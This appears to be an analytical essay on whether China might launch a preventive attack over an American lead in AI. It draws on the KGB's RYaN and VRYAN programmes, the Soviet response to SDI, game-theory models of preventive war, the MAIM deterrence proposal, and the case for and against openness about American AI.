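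Finally, suppose American forces repeatedly show that they can track Chinese submarines. With chances of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.5, he reaches 83 per cent. This step is smaller because the military evidence mainly counts against hype, which he had almost ruled out already. That evidence still matters a great deal for a decision about war, because without it the Americans might be far ahead only at building AI.

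These signals are persuasive together because they go wrong in different ways, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among a larger number of signals that share a weakness. For example, a company can tune a model to a test, but that won't help a navy find submarines, and finding a submarine by luck won't speed up a laboratory's research.

The evidence could reassure Beijing in two ways. It could suggest that China can catch up, for example if the lag stayed short through several American releases while Chinese chip output rose and Chinese laboratories sped up too. The lead would then be real but temporary. The evidence could also suggest that the lead doesn't matter much, for example if the lag grew but American weapons factories and headquarters worked no better than before.

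Good news for Beijing can quickly lower the official's estimate. Suppose the official puts the probability of a durable lead at 45 per cent after the lag widens, and the lag then halves over the following year. If the chance of such a halving is 0.05 under a durable lead, and 0.3 and 0.4 under the other two possibilities, the probability of a durable lead falls to about 10 per cent. An official who had treated 45 per cent as settled might never make that correction.

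### The KGB's watch for a surprise attack

The Soviet Union tried something like this in the 1980s. From 1981 the KGB ran a worldwide network to watch for signs that NATO was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The KGB's catalogue eventually listed 292 indicators, some of them about the White House car park, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that officers were also to look for officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, changes in when secretaries arrived at work, big blood drives, museums moving their treasures, money going to Swiss banks, and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

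Most of these signs would be more likely before a nuclear war than on an ordinary day, but they also have routine causes. Suppose the chance of an attack tomorrow is one in a million, and a full car park is ten times as likely before an attack as on a normal evening. Seeing one should raise the chance to about one in 100,000. If an analyst has six signs of that strength and treats them as independent, he multiplies the odds by ten six times and gets a 50 per cent chance of attack. A seventh sign raises it to 91 per cent. But one late meeting about the budget could fill the car park, bring in the secretaries early and pull officials away from dinner, in which case the signs after the first would add almost nothing.

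The KGB knew about part of this problem. In August 1984 one of its generals, Shapkin, visited East Berlin to discuss RYaN with the Stasi, the East German security service. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records his warning that a large number of indicators could mislead the analysts. About a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might need few visible preparations. Shapkin wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker could not skip.

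That rule helps with one kind of mistake. If an attack is impossible without a certain step, analysts who can see that the step hasn't happened can rule out an attack for now. But the essential steps may also be routine in peacetime, so seeing them proves little.

### A score out of 100

The KGB also had a computer model that compared the overall strength of the two superpowers. The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The board calls the model VRYAN, where the added V stands for the Russian word for "surprise".

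KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike first if it became decisively superior. According to the board, the model went into use in 1979 and had a database of 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and natural resources.

The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. They treated 40 as critical, because below it the KGB and the military would tell political leaders they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

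The thresholds and the score come from American intelligence reporting, and the board had not seen the individual data. In a partly blacked-out passage, the board mentions a Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and it could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking.

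The board calls an attack of this kind "preemptive", but it would have been closer to preventive war, because the trigger was a decline in relative strength, which the score measured. Preemption is a response to an attack that seems imminent, and the car parks and blood banks were watched for signs of one.

A score like this can cause alarm even when every input is correct, because someone has to choose the weights. In an invented example, the Soviet Union scores 90 against the American 100 in military strength but only 30 in economic strength. With equal weights its total is 60, which is safe. If the economy counts for three quarters, the same two scores give a total of 45, which is close to critical.

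The designers of the KGB's model reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. Industrial depth mattered enormously in a war that lasted years, but it would matter much less in a nuclear exchange lasting hours. The model may therefore have measured a real decline that had little to do with the danger it was supposed to detect.

Some Soviet inputs may also have been wrong. The American Pershing II missile had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases in West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach targets around Moscow.

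People who see only a single number can't see such choices. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, quotes a claim that results from a computerised Soviet comparison of world power were "highly objective". The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the Politburo found this kind of model especially credible because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers. Several of today's Chinese leaders might also welcome a single score for the American lead in AI. They would need to ask who chose the weights and whether different weights would change the score much.

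### Did Soviet leaders believe an attack was coming?

Historians disagree, and much of the argument is about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Nate Jones, Taylor Downing and others think Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Mark Kramer, Raymond Garthoff and Vojtech Mastny doubt that the world came so close to war.

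American intelligence was divided too. A CIA analysis from December 1983, quoted by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and didn't expect a military confrontation soon. PFIAB later concluded that at least some Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid. It pointed out that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert during Able Archer, and that the military had stopped helping with the harvest.

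The board admitted that some of the strange Soviet behaviour had harmless explanations if one took each event alone, but it chose to treat the events as a pattern. That can be reasonable, since a real war scare would have produced many signs at once. But a propaganda campaign could also have produced several of them, so counting the signs isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Miles thinks the evidence for the frightening version is weak. Four of the most cited accounts, published between 1988 and 1995, are essentially the memories of one man, the KGB officer and British double agent Oleg Gordievsky. Later authors relied on those accounts, so a reader who found the story in a dozen books might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

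However, KGB annual reports and documents from Czechoslovak and Bulgarian archives have helped to substantiate Gordievsky's accounts, according to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog. Miles accepts that RYaN existed but denies that it set off an alarm in November 1983, because he thinks it was still a research project then. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Wolf's note also supports Miles, because in August 1984 the KGB had only just set up a dedicated division and was still planning how computers would evaluate the reports.

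This is hard to reconcile with PFIAB's description of a model that had been running since 1979. The two accounts may partly concern different systems, one for comparing national strength and another for processing signs of an attack. The board's sources may also have exaggerated how well the model worked. The KGB's archives remain mostly closed, so nobody can check either explanation.

Miles has the better evidence on whether RYaN was ready in 1983. But an unfinished computer system doesn't show that Soviet leaders were calm, since the American missiles themselves could have frightened them. Miles also quotes a conversation from July 1981 that suggests what they feared. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told the Stasi's chief that the Americans were preparing for war but didn't want to start one. He thought Washington wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate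 without fighting.

This fear drives preventive war in Fearon's theory. Yet there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders came close to starting a war over it. Their decline may have worried them a great deal, but a nuclear war would have harmed them far more than a few bad bargains.

The KGB kept RYaN going after the tension that had produced it eased. It was still sending out monthly reports in April 1989 and closed the project only in late 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed. By 1984 it had set aside 300 posts for the work, and an agency with that many people looking for signs of an attack will probably keep finding them.

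### Was Star Wars real?

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the research programme known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars to its critics, to develop defences that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Soviet planners feared it mostly in combination with accurate new American missiles. Those missiles might destroy most of the Soviet arsenal in a first strike, and SDI might then stop the rest. Moscow had to decide whether SDI could do this.

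Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet debate from papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The government's Military Industrial Commission appointed a panel of scientists, officers and industry representatives under Evgeny Velikhov to study the programme. Velikhov and his colleagues also ran a public study with help from American scientists, and the armed forces did their own reviews.

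These experts could draw on the Soviet Union's own attempt in the 1970s to build lasers that could shoot down warheads. The main project had ended in 1978 because the lasers didn't perform well enough. Velikhov's panel concluded that even prototypes of weapons based on lasers and similar technologies were unlikely before about 2000.

The panel found that the Americans were spending real money on real SDI research but were unlikely to get a working weapon from it for well over a decade. For a government worried about a shift in power, this was more useful than a verdict that SDI was simply real or a bluff, because it gave an idea of how much time there was to respond.

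The Soviet defence industry asked for a programme of its own despite the sceptical findings. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large collections of projects, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it, with no commitment to deploy anything. Many of the projects were already years old. The industry even included the Mir space station, probably because a link to SDI made funding more secure.

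Moscow had found a cheaper answer by 1987. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan had refused to limit SDI, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans included missiles that burned out sooner, giving the defence less time to hit them, and others that rotated so a laser couldn't heat one spot for long. Engineers also studied a missile that would split into eight parts early in its flight. Other projects aimed to destroy the American satellites. Most of this used proven technology and cost relatively little.

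The Soviet Union never put the missile countermeasures into service, since they were meant for a future in which arms control had failed. But Podvig thinks that having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and go ahead with arms reductions. The documents show no sign that Moscow ever considered trading away its missiles for limits on SDI, so they give little support to the view of some American writers that SDI forced Moscow to give in. In an earlier summary, Podvig (2013) points out that SDI led the Soviet Union to start work on better missiles.

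China could ask its own model builders to assess American claims, as Velikhov's panel did for Moscow. They know from experience which claims are plausible, although, like the Soviet defence industry, they would have a stake in how the government responds. Estimating how much time China has would be harder. Velikhov's panel could tell Moscow that it had more than 15 years, partly because a laser weapon in space would need years of visible testing. A Chinese panel would be judging software that may improve every few months, in laboratories it can't see into.

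## Does uncertainty make preventive action more likely or less?

The official in the worked example ended up 83 per cent sure that the American lead was real and durable. Whether that is sure enough to justify an attack depends partly on what he expects to happen if he waits. Doubt is a reason to wait if better evidence will arrive while China can still act on it. If the evidence might come too late, or never, he may decide to attack while still in doubt.

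Political scientists have mostly studied this problem through nuclear weapons programmes, where a rival also has to guess at work it can't see.

### How secrecy can bring an attack on a state that isn't arming

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments. Governments choose to make these investments, so threats can also deter them from doing so. Many accounts of preventive war instead treat the shift as something that happens without such a choice, for example because one economy grows faster than another.

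Their model has two states, a builder and its rival. The builder can invest in arms, which makes it stronger later unless the rival attacks first. If the rival can see everything, the two stay at peace. When the shift in power would hurt the rival more than a war would, the rival would attack as soon as arming began, so the builder never starts. When a war would hurt the rival more, it tolerates the arming.

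Secrecy makes the first case dangerous because the builder might finish arming before the rival notices, which makes arming tempting. The rival knows this, so it can't treat a lack of evidence as proof that the builder isn't arming. The builder would always arm if the rival never attacked without evidence, but if the rival always attacked, arming would be pointless and the attacks would be wasted. In the model, the builder therefore sometimes arms, and the rival sometimes attacks without having seen any evidence.

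Let E be what the shift would take from the rival and give to the builder, W what a preventive war would cost the rival, k the price of arming, and d the chance that the rival detects it. The danger arises when E is larger than both W and k, and when (1 − d)E, the builder's gain from arming multiplied by its chance of going unnoticed, is also larger than k. Debs and Monteiro show in their appendix that the builder then arms with probability

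1/(d + (1 − d)E/W)

and that a rival who sees nothing attacks anyway with probability

1 − k/((1 − d)E)

The table applies these formulas to an invented case in which E is 40, W is 20 and k is 10.

| Chance of detecting arming | Chance that the builder arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a builder that isn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
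| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars much rarer. But the first improvements in detection also encourage arming, because a rival with good intelligence is more willing to trust a lack of evidence, and the side that is arming exploits that trust. Once the chance of detection reaches 75 per cent, arming is no longer worthwhile, and both arming and war disappear.

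When the rival in the model attacks a country that isn't arming, it does so because it has seen no signs of arming but doesn't trust that this means there is none. It never sees false signs of arming, so none of these mistaken wars comes from a false alarm. Real intelligence services also raise false alarms, which could lead to more mistakes.

Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. The threat of an attack that would set a programme back decades deters more countries from arming, but the rival still attacks some that show no sign of doing so.

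### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate the theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq, which they attribute to two problems. Iraq couldn't credibly promise never to develop nuclear weapons, and Washington couldn't be certain that it wasn't already trying. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons and no programme to build them.

Saddam Hussein could have done more to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction. He let United Nations inspectors in but never cooperated fully. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) explains that he thought admitting weakness would damage him at home and in the Arab world, and might encourage Iran or Israel to attack. He also expected his regime to survive a war.

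Washington could risk acting on ambiguous evidence because Iraq had little ability to hit back at the United States. A Chinese leader considering an attack on American data centres would have to take into account that the United States could hit back far more effectively.

### Would better spying calm the attacker?

Jelnov and his co-authors find that poor intelligence can make a government more willing to attack. In their model, a country secretly decides whether to build a bomb, and its enemy's intelligence service reports correctly with a probability that both sides know. A country without a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities, but some leaders would rather be attacked than accept the loss of face.

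If the builder wants the bomb badly enough, it is tempted to risk building one when the enemy's intelligence is weak. The enemy anticipates this, so it attacks whenever its spies report a bomb and sometimes when they report none. In the paper's example, the spies are right 80 per cent of the time and the overall chance of an attack is 73 per cent. Even when there is no bomb and the spies correctly say so, the enemy attacks an unopened facility 37.5 per cent of the time.

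If spies are right 90 per cent of the time and everything else is unchanged, the same equations give an overall chance of attack of only about 18 per cent. Once accuracy passes about 86 per cent, the enemy stops attacking altogether after reports that there is no bomb. (The paper prints 82, but its own formula gives 86.) Even the builder benefits from accurate spying, because it is less likely to be attacked.

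*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another state's nuclear programme over several years and holds off attacking until success seems imminent. Chance affects both when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, so that state may be surprised by a finished bomb or may attack a programme that was further behind than it looked. Bas and Coe report that the historical record fits this model, with a programme's progress and intelligence services' beliefs about it explaining most of what happened between would-be nuclear powers and the states that might have attacked them.

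They also warn that better monitoring can encourage states to build. One possible reason is that a well-informed observer can safely wait until late to attack, which gives the builder time to get through the early stages. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's result. In the table above, the builder also arms more often as detection improves, until detection is good enough to deter the builder altogether.

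### Where AI breaks the models

In all three models, a single government decides whether to build. American AI companies build for customers and investors, and might keep building even if Washington feared an attack. Their building also reveals less about the government's intentions, because a new data centre is evidence that a company expects to sell AI. A hidden enrichment plant reveals more, since it suggests that a government may want a bomb.

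Saddam's rivals couldn't see whether he was investing in weapons at all. Beijing can watch American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, though it can't see how much power the spending will produce. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state arms openly only if attacking it would hurt its rival more than the shift in power would. American companies are building data centres openly, as one would expect if an attack would hurt China too much to be a serious threat. But one would expect the same if the companies had never thought about an attack.

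AI also has no clear endpoint. Bas and Coe's observer is waiting for a bomb, which either exists or doesn't. Jelnov and his co-authors use a slightly looser definition, counting a country as having a bomb if it is a year or two away from one. With AI, people who have used the same model disagree about whether AGI has arrived. An observer who plans to attack just before the last step might never recognise that step, or might mistake an ordinary product launch for it.

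The largest difference is that the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. Jelnov and his co-authors have in mind pinpoint strikes such as Israel's on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981, which killed 11 people. In Debs and Monteiro's model, if retaliation makes W larger than E, there is no war, no matter how poor the rival's intelligence is. Their theory therefore gives much less reason to fear a preventive war between China and the United States than one against Iraq. But a cyber attack that Beijing could deny might not provoke a large response, so W could still be small for sabotage.

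### What waiting is worth

A calculation shows when doubt should keep a leader from attacking. Let q be the probability that the harmful power shift is real, L the loss that an attack would prevent if it is, and C the losses the attacker would suffer by attacking. An attack today has an expected value of qL − C, because the attacker suffers C whether or not the shift is real.

Now suppose that waiting will reveal the truth, but that there is a chance r that by then it will be too late to act. If he waits, he attacks only if the shift is real and there is still time, and gains L − C. Waiting is therefore worth q(1 − r)(L − C). As long as L is larger than C, it is the better choice when

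q < C/(C + r(L − C))

If C is larger than L, attacking is a mistake even if a leader is certain that the shift is real. The table gives the confidence a leader would need for attacking to be better than waiting, with L set at 100.

| Cost of attacking | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 57% | 40% |
| 80 | 98% | 89% | 80% |

At a cost of 40, the official who is 83 per cent sure should wait if his chance of missing the opportunity to act is 10 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent. His 83 per cent covers only whether the lead is real and durable. He must also judge whether Washington would use it against China, and if he puts that at 80 per cent, q is only 66 per cent.

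Sabotage is less attractive than the top row suggests, because a low-cost attack usually achieves less and the threshold depends on cost relative to the loss avoided. Suppose malware that delays a training run by three months costs China 10 and avoids a loss of only 15. China would then need 95 per cent confidence at r = 0.1 and 80 per cent at r = 0.5, which is more than it would need for the attack that costs 40.

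The longer a leader must wait for evidence, the lower the threshold for attacking. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that he loses the ability to act, and he needs three years to learn the truth, he has a 27 per cent risk of being too late. The threshold for an attack that brings a loss of 40 is then 71 per cent. If he needs ten years, as he might with productivity statistics, the threshold is 51 per cent. So an early, rough answer about the American lead may do more to prevent a war than a precise one in the 2030s.

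Waiting is also worth less if he may learn nothing from it. If the truth has only an even chance of coming out, the thresholds of 87 and 57 per cent fall to 79 and 50. If he expects to learn nothing, the threshold is 40 per cent whatever r is, because he has no reason to wait. Uncertainty therefore restrains a leader much less if he expects American laboratories to remain a mystery than if he expects to learn the truth in time.

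### How quickly could the chance to act disappear?

The size of r depends on how one expects AI to develop. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI far beyond human ability to emerge through many small steps, in some fields well before others. Scientific discoveries will still need to be checked and factories will still need to be built. If he is right, no single month will settle who dominates, and r is small. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't see a moment approaching when China would be at a profound disadvantage.

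Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the Perry World House and RAND volume, was also thinking in years. In September 2025 he didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that major economies and armies would need more than a few years to integrate it. If METR's estimate is right, progress has since sped up, at least at Anthropic. That weakens his first assumption more than his second, because armies still have to learn to use models that companies can train in months.

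The case for a large r depends on AI speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might still take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if its rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly.

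Proof that American AI research had begun to accelerate itself would be dangerous because it would raise both q, by making the shift look more real, and r, by making the time to respond look shorter. Take a Chinese leader who puts q at 20 per cent and r at 0.1, and faces a cost of 40. If only q rises, to 60 per cent, he should still wait, because the threshold for acting is 87 per cent. If only r rises, to 0.5, the threshold falls to 57 per cent, but he should still wait because q is 20 per cent. If both rise, q is above the threshold and waiting is no longer the better choice.

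Scepticism in China about superintelligence may delay this moment. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, predicts that China will follow American AI closely and says American companies are unlikely to be able to keep their technical progress secret. But it notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war for now. However, sceptics who turn out to be wrong will find out late, when they have less time to respond.

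### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on the fear of attack to deter any country from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They expect rival great powers to disable such a project, with methods ranging from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If every government knows this, none should dare to try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

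Debs and Monteiro's model gives the proposal some support, because in the model a credible threat of attack deters a visible attempt to arm. The threat works only if the state making it is likely to notice the attempt, can bear the consequences of attacking, and can make the other state understand what would trigger an attack.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that AI meets these conditions. They don't find the threat credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious threshold for an attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, by requiring both sides to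 be ready to strike first.

The point about hundreds of targets is the weaker part of the reply, because an attacker would not need to hit every data centre in the country to spoil one training run. But the company could repair the damage and start again, so the attacker would have to break in repeatedly, and each attempt would give American investigators another chance to trace the attacks.

The lack of a threshold is harder to overcome. Nuclear powers could agree on what a missile launch was, but nobody has defined a bid for AI dominance in a way that separates it from building the next commercial model, which American companies do every few months. An American president who wanted to avoid provoking China wouldn't know what to forbid. A Chinese leader would have to choose his own threshold, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and Washington might learn what it was only after crossing it.

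A MAIM threat could also speed up the race. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a country able to reach superintelligence before an attack came might then be able to prevent it. A government that believed this would have a reason to hurry and to hide its work, which would leave its rival with less time and worse evidence.

### The likelier attacker

The high thresholds in the table fit Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of war over AGI. The waiting calculation may also explain why they thought a state was more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, so its q may be low, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do. The state with AGI may also expect it to make an attack easier, by finding targets or disabling defences.

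If the United States reached AGI first, it would have a monopoly to protect, and China's AI laboratories would be the obvious targets for a strike. A Chinese leader who expected that could see an early attack as a way to avoid being attacked later. His L would then include the damage from a future American strike as well as the bad bargains that Fearon's theory predicts. There is no public evidence that anyone in Beijing reasons this way.

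The study's low estimate also depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, discussed the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. He writes that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become might make leaders more willing to attack, but not telling them means hoping that the technology brings stability when it arrives.

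*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies a similar problem in American arguments for racing. These arguments assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, China should also see an American victory as a threat to its survival, and the race gives it a reason to go to war.

### Why a follower might prefer to wait

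More generally, Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about how close anyone is to AGI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone actually is. A Chinese leader who wrongly expected a decisive American advantage could be as dangerous as one who was right. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he concedes that Washington's statements carry little weight compared with those of companies trying to attract investment.

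But a frightened leader still has to decide that force would help, and Mueller thinks many discussions of AI and war skip this step. Leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky, though not always. Japan's leaders, for example, attacked the United States in 1941 out of desperation. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

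He also describes two reasons why they might not. One is that China could choose to be a fast follower, letting the Americans pay for the discovery and then using it more effectively. An attack would damage the research China hoped to copy, and Chinese spies would be more useful collecting American methods than sabotaging American computers. Chinese companies were about six months behind in August 2026, which suggests that they can follow quickly, at least while they have enough chips and the Americans keep publishing or selling what they make.

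The other reason is that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI built by a private company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would support that doubt. But a Chinese planner could expect the government to take control of a company once its technology became important enough, so this doubt is less reassuring than the prospect of catching up.

Fast following makes an attack more harmful to China, which would lose access to American ideas, and reduces the loss an attack would prevent, since China expects to get the technology anyway. If C rises from 40 to 50 and L falls from 100 to 60, the confidence China needs before attacking rises from 57 to 91 per cent at r = 0.5. Tighter American controls on chips and models would push these numbers back towards the original ones.

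China could also reduce L by preparing to live with an American lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this approach to the United States: whoever reaches AGI first, Washington should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Beijing could do the same by hiding more of its missile launchers and protecting its military networks. With less to fear from being behind, it would need stronger evidence before an attack made sense and would have more time to collect it.

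### Not knowing who would win

Uncertainty can also concern the fighting itself. In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon suggests that AI-driven hacking could make war slightly less likely. If each side might have broken into the other's networks, neither could be sure that its own missiles and radars would work in a war, and that doubt should make both slower to start one. Fearon limits this argument to cases where the two sides are about equally good at hacking. A side that could clear intruders from its own networks and disable its enemy's would have much more reason for confidence.

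Rendall and colleagues fear the opposite result. An army may not know that an enemy has compromised its networks, and may enter a confrontation overconfident. Both sides could then expect to win. This is Fearon's first explanation for war, in which each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Whether hacking makes generals cautious or overconfident depends on whether they suspect an intrusion, and a successful intruder tries to keep them from suspecting one.

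These calculations assume that China would be starting a war from peace. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to apply pressure. Once the two countries were fighting, Beijing would already have suffered much of the loss that war would bring. If hitting American data centres added only 10 to its losses instead of 40, the confidence it needed at r = 0.5 would fall from 57 to 18 per cent. The added losses could still be very high, because an attack on the American mainland might turn a regional war into a nuclear one.

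## Would more openness about American AI calm Beijing or alarm it?

If uncertainty about American AI can push a frightened leader to attack, Washington might reduce that risk by letting Beijing see more. Chinese officials would still have to decide how much to believe, because nearly everyone who describes American AI to them has something to gain from the description.

### Who gains from what Beijing reads

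Companies raising money gain from seeming to be ahead. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading. A sceptic in Beijing would notice the timing. But misleading investors is illegal in the United States, so he could infer that Anthropic's managers probably believed what they said. He couldn't infer that the faster pace would last, because the statement rested partly on forecasts. Companies that lobby for tighter chip controls have a slightly different incentive, to make the American lead sound both valuable and easy to lose.

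Anthropic cut key evidence from the public version of METR's October 2026 assessment, and said it did so to protect its methods. METR had seen that evidence before making its estimate, so it is more likely that Anthropic has methods worth copying than that the evidence was weak.

Officials gain from sounding dominant, especially when they have a policy to defend. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China might be several years behind on chips, according to a Reuters report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes. Beijing knows better than Bessent how well Huawei's chips work, so it would learn little from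 him about the size of the gap and more about American intentions. He called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### The case for letting Beijing see

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the 2025 volume from Perry World House and RAND that the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields, and assumes it is 15 to 30 years away. Until then, each government will know that its rival is working on something powerful without knowing how far along it is. Kreps draws on Robert Jervis, who showed that governments tend to assume the worst when they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. She blames this kind of uncertainty for the repeated crises between Washington and Moscow from 1945 to 1962.

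Kreps proposes moderate openness. Governments and rival companies could see test results, the scale of training and the computing power behind it, while designs and training data stayed secret. She would also prefer fast, visible progress to slow, hidden progress, because it would shorten the dangerous period. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. He also expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the dangerous period would be much shorter than Kreps assumes.

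Much of what Kreps asks for already exists, in government tests of released models and satellite images of data centres. Beijing can see least of the work inside the laboratories and secret military programmes, and the moderate openness she proposes would leave most of that hidden. Kreps concedes that a state which opens up while its rival stays secretive may end up worse off, so she expects openness to come in small steps. Debs and Monteiro's model gives her some support, because it predicts fewer wars when investment is visible, but only if the state that is building stops when it knows its rival can see it.

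### When the truth is frightening

More openness about American AI would reassure Beijing if the American lead is small or China can close it, but would confirm its fears if the lead is large and lasting.

In the earlier example, an attack does China 40 units of harm and prevents a loss of 100, so an official who expects to learn nothing more has reason to attack only if he is over 40 per cent sure of the danger. If he assumes that Washington would exploit a lasting lead, and puts the chance of such a lead at 15 per cent, he won't attack while the Americans keep their secrets. If they reveal everything, there is an 85 per cent chance that the news will calm him and a 15 per cent chance that it will give him a reason to attack. By his own estimate, openness raises the chance of an attack from zero to 15 per cent.

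A colleague who starts at 60 per cent would attack if the secrecy continued, so full disclosure lowers the chance that he attacks from 100 to 60 per cent. Openness therefore helps most when Beijing is already badly frightened, and it can do harm when Beijing is relaxed. There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders expect the lead to last, which suggests they are closer to the first official.

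Washington might try to publish only reassuring news. Chinese officials would soon notice and treat silence as bad news, although the silence would be harder to interpret because companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons.

Keeping a large lead secret is also risky, because Beijing might discover it late and all at once. An early warning would give China time to protect itself. If China could prepare so well that an attack would prevent a loss of only 35, an attack that caused it a loss of 40 would make no sense, even to an official who was certain of the danger.

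### Evidence about intentions

Test scores and chip counts are evidence of American capability, but not of how Washington would use it. The official in the last section was 83 per cent sure that the United States had a real and durable lead and 80 per cent sure that Washington would use such a lead against China, which made him 66 per cent sure of both. Perfect evidence of the lead would raise that to 80 per cent. Washington could then calm him only by changing his mind about its intentions.

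Patell and Guest examine a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States would convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI allowed it to. A private assurance won't achieve this, because a government that planned to dominate China would give one just as readily.

They therefore look at costly signals of restraint. Spending money up front is a poor signal, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while its power grows, and so would pay just as readily. A public pledge is somewhat better, since breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But American voters might not mind a broken promise to a rival, and a dominant country might stop caring what others thought of it.

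A more promising option is for the United States to offer a deposit by keeping a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If Washington broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. Someone would have to decide how large the deposit should be, and an aggressive United States might be able to retake the chips by force, though it would have to do so at the same time as it moved against China.

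All these signals get weaker as the stakes grow. A deposit worth 50 would restrain a government that stood to gain 40 by breaking its word, but not if AI raised the gain to 400.

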